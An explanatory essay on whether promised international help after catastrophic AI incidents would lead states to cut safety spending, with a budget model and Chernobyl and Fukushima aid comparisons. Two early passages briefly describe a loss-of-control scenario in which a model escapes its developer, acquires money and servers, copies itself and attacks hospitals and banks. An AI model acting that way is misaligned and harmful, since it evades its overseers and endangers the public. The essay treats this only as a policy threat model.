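# Whether Moral Hazard Is a Serious Worry for Catastrophic AI Incidents

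## What is moral hazard, and what help could follow an AI catastrophe?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists know it best from insurance, but it can arise wherever one party expects another to cover its losses. In 2026, governments began to agree on ways of warning one another about serious AI incidents, and an obvious next step would be a promise to help any country where one occurs. Such help could save many lives, but it might also lead a government to spend less on prevention, because other countries would bear part of the damage.

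A bicycle lock shows how this works. Suppose a bicycle is worth €1,000, and a good lock costs €40 a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 15% to 5%. Without insurance, the lock reduces the owner's average loss from theft by €100 a year (a tenth of €1,000), so the owner buys it. If a policy repays 80% of the bicycle's value, a theft costs the owner only €200, and the lock reduces the average loss by only €20 a year. Even an honest owner then has reason not to spend €40 on the lock. Without it, theft is three times as likely, and the insurer pays most of the bill.

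Insurers respond by making customers bear part of every loss and by refusing claims for bicycles left unlocked. Refusing claims works only if the insurer can find out whether the bicycle was locked, so moral hazard is worst where precautions are hard to observe. A government's supervision of its AI companies is much harder to observe than whether a bicycle was locked.

When the analogy is applied to states, the bicycle owner corresponds to the source state, where someone developed or ran the AI system behind an incident. The lock corresponds to prevention, which is the spending and rules that lower the chance of an incident, such as those for testing models before release or guarding them against theft. Emergency help is anything other states give once an incident has begun, whether information, experts, containment, replacement services or money. Moral hazard occurs if the prospect of that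 help leads the source state to cut back on prevention.

A state may invest too little in prevention for reasons unrelated to any expectation of rescue, and people often confuse these reasons with moral hazard. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks societies probably underinvest in AI safety. Mengesha argues that companies also put too little into robustness, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning, because they profit from speed and market share while the benefits of robustness go to everybody. Governments are in a similar position when an incident would do much of its damage abroad. A finance ministry has little reason to budget for harm to foreigners, even with no prospect of emergency help.

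Free-riding is a separate problem, in which a state relies on what others spend on prevention before anything has gone wrong. If one country's rules keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands, its neighbours are safer too, so each country would prefer that another paid. Mengesha describes robustness as this kind of public good, which benefits many parties while the burden falls on those who slow down or keep capacity in reserve. The same paper draws on experiments in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert a climate catastrophe. Although no player was counting on a rescue, contributions collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

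Moral hazard differs from the other two in that withdrawing the promise of help would strengthen prevention. If prevention would stay just as weak, the promise is not the cause. No treaty yet promises such help, so problems with safety spending in 2026 are poor evidence of moral hazard, although a government might already count on a rescue that nobody has promised.

### What counts as a catastrophe

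Most AI failures would never require help from abroad. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on large AI developers that took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar threshold for an AI catastrophe, at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. According to the paper, this is consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disaster relief. By these standards, a catastrophic AI incident is an event that arises from the development, use or failure of AI and kills many people or does billions of dollars of damage.

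That category ranges from something like a bad industrial accident, which a rich state could handle alone but a poor one perhaps could not, to events that would overwhelm any state. The threshold also leaves open who decides whether an incident has crossed it, and a government seeking help would benefit if the incident qualified.

California, the European Union and China recognise similar routes to an AI catastrophe. A model may give a terrorist group the knowledge to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It may escape its developer's control, acquire its own money and computers, and spread copies of itself, which specialists call loss of control. Or attackers may use AI to break into the computer systems that run power grids, hospitals or banks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation of human behaviour.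 In any of these cases, the victims may live far from the laboratory that built the model.

### What outsiders could do

Suppose that a model has escaped from a laboratory in one country and now runs on rented servers in several others, from which it attacks hospitals and banks. Other states could offer the source state help of five kinds:

- Warnings and technical information: where the model is active, how it breaks into systems, and which repairs keep it out.
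- Expert teams: engineers who can trace the copies and rebuild damaged networks, which matters most to countries that have few such people.
- Containment: shutting down the servers, blocking the model's traffic and freezing the accounts from which it pays its bills.
- Replacement computing or services: spare data-centre capacity, or a substitute AI system, for hospitals and banks that have lost theirs or have had to switch them off.
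- Money: grants, loans or compensation for the damage.

After an attack with an engineered virus the items would change, to laboratory teams, vaccines and hospital beds, but the headings would still serve.

Containment is the form of help a source state needs most. It has no authority to shut down a server on foreign soil, so it depends on the state where the server is located. That state usually has its own victims to protect, so acting would help it too. Money comes later, after the damage is done, and only shifts the loss from one government to another. The five forms of help also differ in how much they might tempt a government to relax its prevention efforts.

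Someone also has to pay for teams and computers that stand idle in most years. Every state would like the others to keep this reserve, so free-riding is again a problem. Mengesha finds the whole field of response underdeveloped. Companies' safety policies focus on testing models and restricting their use, while there are few proposals for managing a crisis across companies and governments. People who had never discussed their plans with one another would have to start doing so during the emergency.

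### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Zhang and colleagues compare several jurisdictions' domestic rules for reporting incidents quickly. Under SB 53, developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. China's September 2025 guidelines for companies that offer generative AI give advice for every stage from preparation to recovery. All of these measures cover companies' dealings with their own authorities. Commitments between governments are looser. The main agreements of 2026 concern notice, and none of them includes a promise of help.

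The United States and China took the most prominent step. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). China's State Council confirmed the agreement a day later in almost the same words; both statements appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Economic officials had already discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats when they met in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*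 (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a fuller description on 10 November. He described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on the eve of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. Bessent's account of that meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers human involvement in military decisions, along with chips and trade, but does not mention help after an incident.

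On 9 November, between the two summits, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The French president's office published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, did not sign, so they have only their own channel.

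The Paris signatories committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. They called rapid alerts essential for coordinating collective responses and limiting the consequences of an incident. No other agreement of the year comes as close to offering help. On joint action, though, the signatories only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

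Another passage of the declaration would work against moral hazard if governments acted on it. The policy makers recognised a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A source state whose companies had to compensate foreign victims would have more reason to insist on prevention.

Two calls for wider agreements followed later in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other things, his office announced. Both are invitations to negotiate and do not commit any state to send help.

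### Why promise help at all

The usual model for such help comes from nuclear power. States adopted the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It lets a member ask any other member or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help, wherever the accident began. A member that is asked must promptly say whether it can help, but it need not help. The AI arrangements of 2026 more closely resemble a companion treaty of the same date, which covers notification. The IAEA also runs a centre for nuclear emergencies, and *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) suggests that a similar body could help countries prepare for AI emergencies.

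Help after an AI catastrophe could limit the damage. Mengesha notes that even prevention that is 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure. Promising help in advance could also encourage prompt reporting. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. A two-day delay might be too long to contain an AI model that can copy itself.

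Consider a government that learns of an AI incident before anyone abroad does. Reporting it has a cost, which may include embarrassment, lost sales for its companies, claims for compensation and clues about secret systems. Call that cost C. Silence carries a risk instead: a chance q that the truth comes out anyway, followed by a cost L for having hidden it. If early reporters receive help worth H, and concealers receive none, the government does better to report whenever

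H > C − qL.

With no help on offer, H is zero, and the government reports only if the expected cost of discovery, qL, exceeds C.

Governments could also change the other terms. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which lowers C for companies. States could adopt the same principle among themselves. The Paris signatories promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would raise q. Penalties for concealment would raise L, but they are hard to impose on states. Wasil explains that the IAEA cannot punish a country and can only refer it to the UN Security Council. He gives the example of Syria, which lost its privileges in the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban in 2021 but escaped stricter measures in the Security Council, where it had the support of Russia, a veto holder. The case for rewarding disclosure is stronger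 when punishment is this uncertain.

The reward works only if it depends on reporting early. If a state that hides an incident for two weeks receives the same help as one that reports within the hour, H appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Humanitarian pressure makes this condition hard to keep, because refusing help to a state that reports late means abandoning people who had no part in the concealment. An offer generous enough to persuade a state to report early also reduces what that state loses from an incident it failed to prevent.

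## How much would promised help change a government's safety spending?

How much a promise of help weakens prevention depends on how a government sets its safety budget. Economists usually treat that decision as a trade-off between paying for safety every year and suffering a rare loss. A small model of this trade-off can give a rough estimate of moral hazard and show which features of a promise matter most.

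### A model of the safety budget

Suppose a government spends s billion dollars a year on prevention. With no spending at all, the yearly chance of a catastrophic incident would be p₀. Every extra billion removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the chance p is

p = p₀·exp(−ks).

Here exp is the exponential function, and k measures how effective the spending is. If k is 0.5, each extra billion dollars removes about 39% of the risk that remains. The first billion reduces risk the most because there is more risk to remove at the start.

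Suppose also that the government is risk-neutral, which means that it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. Write D for the part of its own loss that the government must bear itself. Its average cost each year is then

s + p·D,

the money it spends on prevention plus the damage it expects to suffer. To make this sum as small as possible, the government keeps raising s until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected damage. An extra dollar prevents k·p·D dollars of damage, so the best budget is the one at which k·p·D equals 1. That condition fixes the chance of an incident, and the first equation then gives the spending needed to reach it. With asterisks for the government's best choice and ln for the natural logarithm,

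p* = 1/(kD)

s* = ln(k·p₀·D)/k.

A state with twice as much to lose therefore spends enough to halve the chance of an incident.

If nobody has promised help, D is the whole of the state's own loss, L. Emergency help that removes or repays a share a of that loss leaves the state with D = (1 − a)L. Putting this into the formula for p* shows that the promise multiplies the chance of an incident by

1/(1 − a),

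while yearly spending falls by ln(1/(1 − a))/k.

### The base case

Suppose an incident would cost the source state $500 billion, including the value of lives lost. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy, so an incident that killed 20,000 people at home and did $300 billion of other damage would reach that total. Suppose also that outside harm, the damage in other countries, is another $500 billion, that the yearly chance of an incident with no prevention is 10%, and that k is 0.5. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody has measured p₀ or k for AI catastrophes.

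Without a promise of help, the government in this base case spends $6.44 billion a year on safety, which cuts the annual chance of an incident from 10% to 0.4%, or one incident every 250 years on average. The state's own expected loss is then $2.0 billion a year (0.4% of $500 billion). Expected outside harm is also $2.0 billion a year, but the government ignores it when setting its budget.

That budget can be checked against a rule from cybersecurity. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb used the same trade-off to study how much a company should spend to protect its data. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that, for two broad classes of curve relating spending to risk, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss the company would expect if it did nothing. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presents the figure as a practical benchmark for executives. The exponential curve also satisfies the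 rule, because its ratio of spending to expected loss is ln(x)/x, where x is k·p₀·D, and this peaks at 1/e, or about 37%. In the base case the government would expect to lose $50 billion a year if it did nothing, and it spends about 13% of that. This is well below the limit, though the rule cannot show whether k is realistic.

Now suppose other states promise $10 billion in cash after an incident, which is 2% of the state's own loss. Spending falls by about $0.04 billion a year, or $40 million. Expected outside harm rises by about $0.04 billion. Larger promises have the following effects:

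| Covered share of own loss | Spending on prevention ($bn a year) | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected outside harm ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.44 | 0.40% | 2.00 |
| 2% | 6.40 | 0.41% | 2.04 |
| 10% | 6.23 | 0.44% | 2.22 |
| 25% | 5.86 | 0.53% | 2.67 |
| 50% | 5.05 | 0.80% | 4.00 |
| 80% | 3.22 | 2.00% | 10.00 |
| 96% | 0 | 10.00% | 50.00 |

The chance of an incident rises slowly at first and then steeply as promised help covers more of the loss. Covering a quarter of the loss raises the chance by a third, while covering four-fifths, the share in the bicycle policy, multiplies it by five. A modest cut in spending can hide a large increase in risk. When help covers half the loss, the government cuts its safety budget by only 22%, yet the chance of an incident doubles, because the $1.39 billion it no longer spends would have halved the remaining risk.

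With half cover, the source state saves $1.39 billion a year on prevention. Its helpers must provide $250 billion if an incident occurs. At a 0.8% annual chance, that is an expected $2.0 billion a year. Expected outside harm rises by another $2.0 billion a year, and the world as a whole is $2.6 billion a year worse off.

### The share matters more than the sum

The multiplier 1/(1 − a) doesn't depend on the size of the loss or on how effective the spending is. A promise to repay half the damage therefore doubles the chance of an incident whether the damage is $5 billion or $5 trillion, as long as the state still spends something on prevention.

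A fixed sum, by contrast, weakens prevention least for the worst catastrophes, because it covers a smaller share of a larger loss. A promise of $10 billion covers 2% of the loss in the base case, but it would cover 20% of a $50 billion loss. A state facing that smaller loss would cut its spending from $1.83 billion to $1.39 billion a year, and its yearly chance of an incident would rise from 4% to 5%. If the loss were $5 trillion, the same promise would reduce spending by only about $4 million.

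Doubt about the promise reduces the effect further. To a risk-neutral government, an even chance of receiving $10 billion is worth the same as a certain $5 billion, so it counts as cover for 1% of the loss. Conversely, a government that expects a rescue worth half its loss will behave as if a treaty guaranteed that amount, whatever other states have signed.

A given covered share does cause more absolute harm abroad when safety spending is less effective. Suppose k is 0.1, so that an extra billion dollars removes just under 10% of the remaining risk. The government then spends $16.1 billion a year and still faces a 2% chance of an incident, so expected outside harm is $10 billion. The $10 billion promise adds about $0.2 billion to that, five times as much as in the base case.

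Even so, a 2% share distorts spending much less than the government's disregard for foreign victims' losses, which exists without any promise. If the government in the base case counted them as its own, D would be $1,000 billion, and it would spend $7.82 billion a year and bring the chance of an incident down to 0.2%. Ignoring those losses doubles that chance. A promise of help would have to cover half the state's own loss to double it again.

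### Would help attract states to risky development?

A promise of help could also affect whether a state develops dangerous AI at all. Legal scholars distinguish care, which is how cautiously people do something, from activity, which is how much of it they do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. Insurance can distort both. For a state, the safety budget is a measure of care, and hosting a frontier AI industry is a matter of activity.

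In the model, the state accepts the industry if its yearly benefits exceed s* + p*·D, the full cost of living with the risk. Since p* is 1/(kD), the term p*·D is always 1/k, which is $2.0 billion in the base case. More generous help reduces the damage the state would bear per incident, but incidents become more frequent in the same proportion, so the full cost falls only by what the state saves on prevention.

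Without help, the state would let the industry go ahead only if it were worth at least $8.44 billion a year to the state. The $10 billion promise lowers that minimum by $0.04 billion, and cover for half the loss lowers it to $7.05 billion. Help therefore changes the decision only for states that were close to indifferent. An industry worth $50 billion a year would go ahead in all three cases, and one worth $5 billion would not go ahead in any of them.

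This result is less secure than the one about care, because it assumes that enough spending could reduce the risk almost to zero. Jones uses the same exponential curve for the danger of human extinction from AI but adds a floor, and in his main example no amount of spending removes more than half the risk. Suppose the base case also included a 1% yearly chance of an incident that no spending could prevent. Cover for half the loss would still cut spending by $1.39 billion and add $2.0 billion to expected outside harm. It would also relieve the state of $2.5 billion a year, half the unavoidable damage. The gain from taking up risky development would then be $3.89 billion, nearly three times the spending saved. If much of the danger from AI cannot be prevented, generous help could do more to encourage risky projects than to make governments careless about them.

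### Does the answer depend on the shape of the curve?

The exponential curve is convenient, and it may be wrong. A common alternative is a power law,

p = c·s^(−β),

where c sets the overall level of risk and β measures how quickly spending reduces it. Under this curve, a 1% increase in spending always lowers the chance by about β%. The proportional return on each extra billion therefore shrinks as the budget grows.

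Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a curve of this kind for companies that build products on a large language model. Accidents become rarer as the companies collect more data for safety training, in line with the scaling laws that researchers have found for AI systems generally. Tsoy notes that the formula is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. Tsoy applies it to lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The curve is therefore a reasonable alternative to try, but the paper provides no evidence that catastrophes follow it.

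Minimising s + p·D as before gives

s* = (β·c·D)^(1/(1+β)).

A covered share a now multiplies the chance of an incident by

(1 − a)^(−β/(1+β)).

The fraction β/(1+β) is always less than 1, so the rise is smaller than under the exponential curve. If β is 1, for example, cover for half the loss raises the chance by 41%, whereas the exponential curve doubles it. A closer comparison uses a power law that matches the base case before any promise, with spending of $6.44 billion and a chance of 0.4%, which requires a β of about 3.2. Cover for half the loss then raises expected outside harm from $2.0 billion to about $3.4 billion a year, and the $10 billion promise raises it by $0.03 billion. The results vary many times over with the share of the loss covered, but only by about a quarter with the choice of curve.

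The two curves differ more sharply at very low budgets. Under the exponential curve, the government spends nothing when k·p₀·D is below 1, because even the first dollar of prevention then saves less than a dollar of expected damage. In the base case, this would happen if the state had to bear less than $20 billion of its loss, which is why spending in the table reaches zero at 96% cover. Further help could not reduce it any more. Under the power law, the first dollars prevent so much expected damage that a government always spends something, though the formula is not credible near zero spending, where it gives probabilities above 100%.

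Even without a promise of help, a country that stood to lose only $15 billion would spend nothing on prevention in the model, so offering it help would make no difference to its safety. Jones finds a similar threshold. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income but was zero in 33% of simulations, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

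### The economics behind the model

The model is a simple case of one in Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 paper, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. The paper distinguishes self-protection, which is spending that makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which is spending that makes a loss smaller. Prevention is self-protection. In their model, as Healthcare Economist summarises it, a person keeps adding protection until the benefit of a lower chance of loss equals the cost of having less money whether or not the loss happens. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, that condition becomes k·p·D = 1.

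Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance discourages self-protection by narrowing the gap between a good outcome and a bad one, but encourages it if careful customers pay a lower premium. A fair premium would remove moral hazard from the base case. A state with half its loss covered would pay its helpers a premium of p × $250 billion a year and bear the other $250 billion itself if an incident occurred. Its total expected cost would again be p × $500 billion, so it would go back to spending $6.44 billion on prevention.

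Emergency help normally has no premium, so only the discouraging effect remains. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a domestic scheme with something closer to a premium. The government would insure AI developers against disasters and charge a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Trout observes that when the US government gave nuclear operators a similar guarantee, it instead based the fee on each plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. A contribution to an international fund that depended only on a country's wealth would have the same weakness.

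The premium must also respond to precautions that the insurer can see. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) treats separately the cases in which an insurer can and cannot observe the customer's care. The model of the safety budget belongs to the second case, since the help arrives whatever the government spent beforehand. Like Shavell's model, it allows only one possible size of loss. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023), a survey of later work, relaxes that simplification. It shows that when an insurer cannot observe care, the best contract for a risk-averse customer never provides full cover. It always provides some, because the first small amount of insurance meaningfully reduces the customer's risk while barely weakening the incentive to take care.

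That second result points to a bias in the base case, which includes the loss from moral hazard but leaves out the benefit of sharing risk. The model assumes a risk-neutral government, which gains nothing from sharing risk, so cash help counts as a pure loss to the world. A real government facing a $500 billion catastrophe might value $10 billion in the week after it far more than the $40 million a year that the promise is worth on average.

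### What the model leaves out

Risk aversion would also change the safety budget itself, but would not always increase it. Prevention costs the same every year, even in a year when it fails and the government can least afford it. A very cautious government might therefore keep some of the money in reserve.

The model also leaves out the state's spending on reserves, meaning its own capacity to respond. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, extend Ehrlich and Becker's ideas to whole countries, which usually cannot buy insurance on a market. They imagine an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer or stockpile food to make them easier to bear. If separate offices run the two programmes and the stockpile is cheap enough, the island stores so much food that a flood year is no worse than a dry one. The office in charge of dikes then sees no benefit in preventing floods and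 builds nothing, overlooking that rarer floods would make the stockpile cheaper to maintain. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard", and it can happen without foreign help. A government with a well-funded AI emergency agency and a separate, weaker safety regulator could make the same mistake. Foreign help might then replace some of the state's own reserves, and the effect on prevention could be smaller than the formula implies.

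Safety also requires more than the budget shows. Testing a model for longer before release can make a company lose its lead over foreign rivals, and Trout lists competition and overconfidence among the forces that distort precautions before anyone buys insurance. If prevention takes time as well as money, k is effectively lower than it looks from the accounts, and each covered share does more harm. By contrast, a government that is overconfident enough to believe incidents are almost impossible may already be at the corner where it spends nothing, so a promise of help would have little spending left to reduce.

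The model also leaves out change over time. Its government knows p₀ and k, which stay the same from year to year. Real governments would be guessing at both, for systems that change within months, and might revise a safety budget only after a near miss. The resulting errors could easily hide the effect of a promise worth $40 million a year, but probably not the effect of cover for half the loss, which shifts the best budget by more than a billion dollars.

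The model's two remaining assumptions are that whoever sets the budget weighs the country's entire loss, and that emergency help benefits only the source state. The results would change if a minister who cared about only one industry set the budget, or if a containment team also protected hospitals abroad.

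## Why might a state's own losses keep the effect small?

In the base case, help that covers 2% of a state's own loss cuts its safety budget by $40 million a year, while help that covers half the loss doubles the chance of an incident. Moral hazard is a minor problem if real help would fall near the bottom of that range. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 suggest that it would. Both did enormous damage at home, and dozens of countries helped, but they paid for very little of the damage.

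### What foreign help covered after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl is in northern Ukraine, near the border with Belarus, and both republics belonged to the Soviet Union at the time of the 1986 accident. Belarusian officials put their country's loss between 1986 and 2015 at $235 billion, nearly 32 times the republic's 1985 budget. *Социально-экономические последствия катастрофы на Чернобыльской АЭС для Республики Беларусь* (Tsybulka and Shmeleva, 2026) shows that most of this figure is a forecast in 1992 prices. About four-fifths of the total is the expected cost of dealing with the consequences, such as clearing contaminated land and paying benefits to victims.

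Belarus actually spent much less than the official loss. President Alexander Lukashenko said that it had spent just over $22 billion by April 2016 and that foreign aid had come to 1–2% of that, according to *Lukashenko* (2016), a report by the state news agency BelTA. That is $220–440 million, or 0.1–0.2% of the official loss. Lukashenko was complaining about the West and had reason to choose a low figure, but even if aid was ten times what he claimed, it would be less than 2% of the official loss.

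Ukraine received more foreign help because the wrecked reactor stands on its territory. Viktor Yanukovych, then president, said losses would reach nearly $180 billion by 2015, about one year's national income, the Kyiv Post reported. The largest item of foreign help was a steel arch over the reactor. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ran a fund for the site that received more than €1.6 billion from 45 donors, and the bank added €480 million of its own. The total is about $2.4 billion at a recent exchange rate, or 1.3% of Ukraine's loss. The donors include Ukraine, so the foreign share was slightly smaller. WISE International's *Chernobyl remembered; and costing the nuclear disaster* quotes a review that scales another Ukrainian estimate up to $240 billion over thirty years, which would reduce the share to 1.0%. All these figures are rough, and GreenFacts attributes this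 to the lack of market prices in the Soviet economy and the inflation and unstable exchange rates that followed its collapse.

Foreign donations were small compared with the cost of the Fukushima accident, which the Japanese government expected to reach ¥23.4 trillion, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists more than ¥17.5 billion in donations from foreign governments and organisations, and the Japanese Red Cross Society (2011) had received ¥35 billion from its sister societies by August 2011. Americans gave at least $746.1 million privately over five years, according to a survey by JCIE (2016), a Japanese organisation for international exchange. At ¥100 to the dollar, these donations total about ¥127 billion, or 0.5% of the expected cost. That total is certainly too high for the reactor accident alone, because donors were also responding to the earthquake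 and tsunami, and some American gifts probably appear twice. Japan Center for Economic Research's *事故処理費用は50兆～70兆円になる恐れ* (2017) put the eventual cost at ¥50–70 trillion, which would make the share 0.3% or less.

The formula 1/(1 − a) turns these covered shares into effects on prevention. The last column applies each share to the base case, where the government spends $6.44 billion a year.

| Country | Own loss | Foreign help | Covered share | Proportional rise in the chance of an incident | Cut in base-case spending |
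|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | $235bn | $0.2–0.4bn | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.2% | $2–4m a year |
| Ukraine | $180bn | $2.4bn | 1.3% | 1.4% | $27m a year |
| Japan | ¥23.4tn | ¥0.13tn | 0.5% | 0.5% | $11m a year |

Even with Ukraine's covered share, the yearly chance of an incident would rise only from 0.400% to 0.405%. Soviet officials in Moscow, not the governments of Belarus or Ukraine, were responsible for safety at Chernobyl, so the two countries' combined figures are closer to what the source state had at stake. Those figures put the loss at $415 billion and the help at $2.9 billion at most, or 0.7% of the loss.

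Most of the money that victims in Japan received came from inside the country. Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which ran the plant, had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation by March 2026, and the government had advanced it ¥11.50 trillion to do so, according to audit figures in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The auditors calculate that the state will not recover its money before 2050, and possibly not until 2065. Others therefore covered far more of Tepco's losses than of Japan's.

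### Losses that money cannot repay

Insurance works for a stolen bicycle because the owner can buy another. In their 1977 paper *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Philip Cook and Daniel Graham studied things that have no replacement, such as a family heirloom or a child's life. The value of such a thing is the most its owner would pay to have it back. Write r for that sum, W for the owner's wealth, U₁ for the owner's wellbeing with the thing and U₀ for wellbeing without it. Then r satisfies

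U₁(W − r) = U₀(W).

For a bicycle, r is the price of a new one, however rich the owner is, but for something irreplaceable, r usually grows with wealth. If insurance is fairly priced, a rational owner buys cover until an extra dollar would be worth as much after the loss as without it. For a bicycle, that means full compensation. If r grows with wealth, the owner buys less than full cover and remains worse off after the loss, because money is less useful to someone who has lost what they most wanted to spend it on. For example, few parents insure a child's life for a large sum, though most would pay a great deal to keep the child safe.

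A government would also still have some reason to prevent a catastrophe even if other states repaid all the material damage. In the base case, 20,000 deaths account for $200 billion of the $500 billion loss. Repaying the other $300 billion would cover 60% of the total and raise the chance of an incident from 0.4% to 1%. That rise is large, so the deaths alone do not make generous compensation harmless. If the government also counted $500 billion for lost public trust and lost control of important systems, the same payment would cover only 30% of the total, and the chance would rise from 0.2% to 0.29%.

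Official estimates tend to undercount such losses. In Tsybulka and Shmeleva's breakdown, damage to health accounts for only $1.9 billion of Belarus's $235 billion loss. Across all the affected countries, estimates of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl range from 4,000 to 90,000. At the base case's $10 million a life, even 4,000 deaths would be a $40 billion loss.

Fukushima shows how much loss can remain after compensation. More than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May 2026, about 82% of them outside Fukushima prefecture, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Tepco had been unable to send about 60,000 people claim forms for an additional payment, mostly because it could not find them. According to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026), 176 evacuees settled a lawsuit with the company in August 2026,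 and their leader, Seiichi Nakate, called the settlement "far from enough to make up for our indescribable suffering".

Leaders can also lose things that no treaty can restore. Naoto Kan, Japan's prime minister, resigned within six months of the Fukushima accident after heavy criticism of how he handled it. Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. After an AI catastrophe, a government might lose control of its banks, power grid or weapons, and foreign money would not bring that control back.

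Expecting help from foreign engineers might make a government less cautious than expecting cash would, because containment help can prevent some of the losses that money can't replace. In the base case, a foreign team that halved the death toll would remove $100 billion of the loss, or 20%. A government that counted on such a team would accept 1.25 times the chance of an incident that it otherwise would.

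### Why a government might not count on help

After Chernobyl, anyone who relied on foreign promises of help would often have been disappointed. In 1991 the United Nations sought $648 million from Western governments for work ranging from soil decontamination to health care, and it raised about $1 million, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. A donor conference in March 1998 raised $1.4 million, according to the United Nations (1998). Governments gave more readily to the shelter over the reactor, which also protects donor countries from radioactive dust. A 2011 conference in Kyiv secured pledges of about $785 million toward a target of $1 billion, The World (2011) reported.

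Even the Chernobyl shelter may now be underfunded. A Russian drone damaged it in February 2025, and the EBRD expects repairs to cost at least €500 million. By April 2026, donors had initially pledged nearly €100 million, according to Yeni Şafak's *Ukraine, EBRD sign $35M deal for Chernobyl confinement restoration*.

Doubts about whether foreign aid will come weaken moral hazard, because a government relies less on help it may never receive. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical domestic industry or to help the victims of a major disaster at home. The appeals for Chernobyl suggest that foreign governments find it much easier to refuse.

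Help would be least certain when many countries needed it at once. Chatham House, a London research institute, draws lessons for an AI crisis from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which vaccine nationalism and arguments over blame dominated the response even though every country had an interest in controlling the virus. Governments cooperated better in the financial crisis of 2007–08, partly because, according to Chatham House, all the major economies were suffering in the same way and already had institutions that could act. An AI catastrophe that began in one company's laboratory would give other states someone to blame, and AI has no such institutions yet.

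Help can also come with political conditions. In July 1992 the Group of Seven industrial powers promised $700 million to make nuclear plants in the former Soviet republics safer. Ukraine still had Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Western officials then said that treaties barred them from giving it any of the money until it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported.

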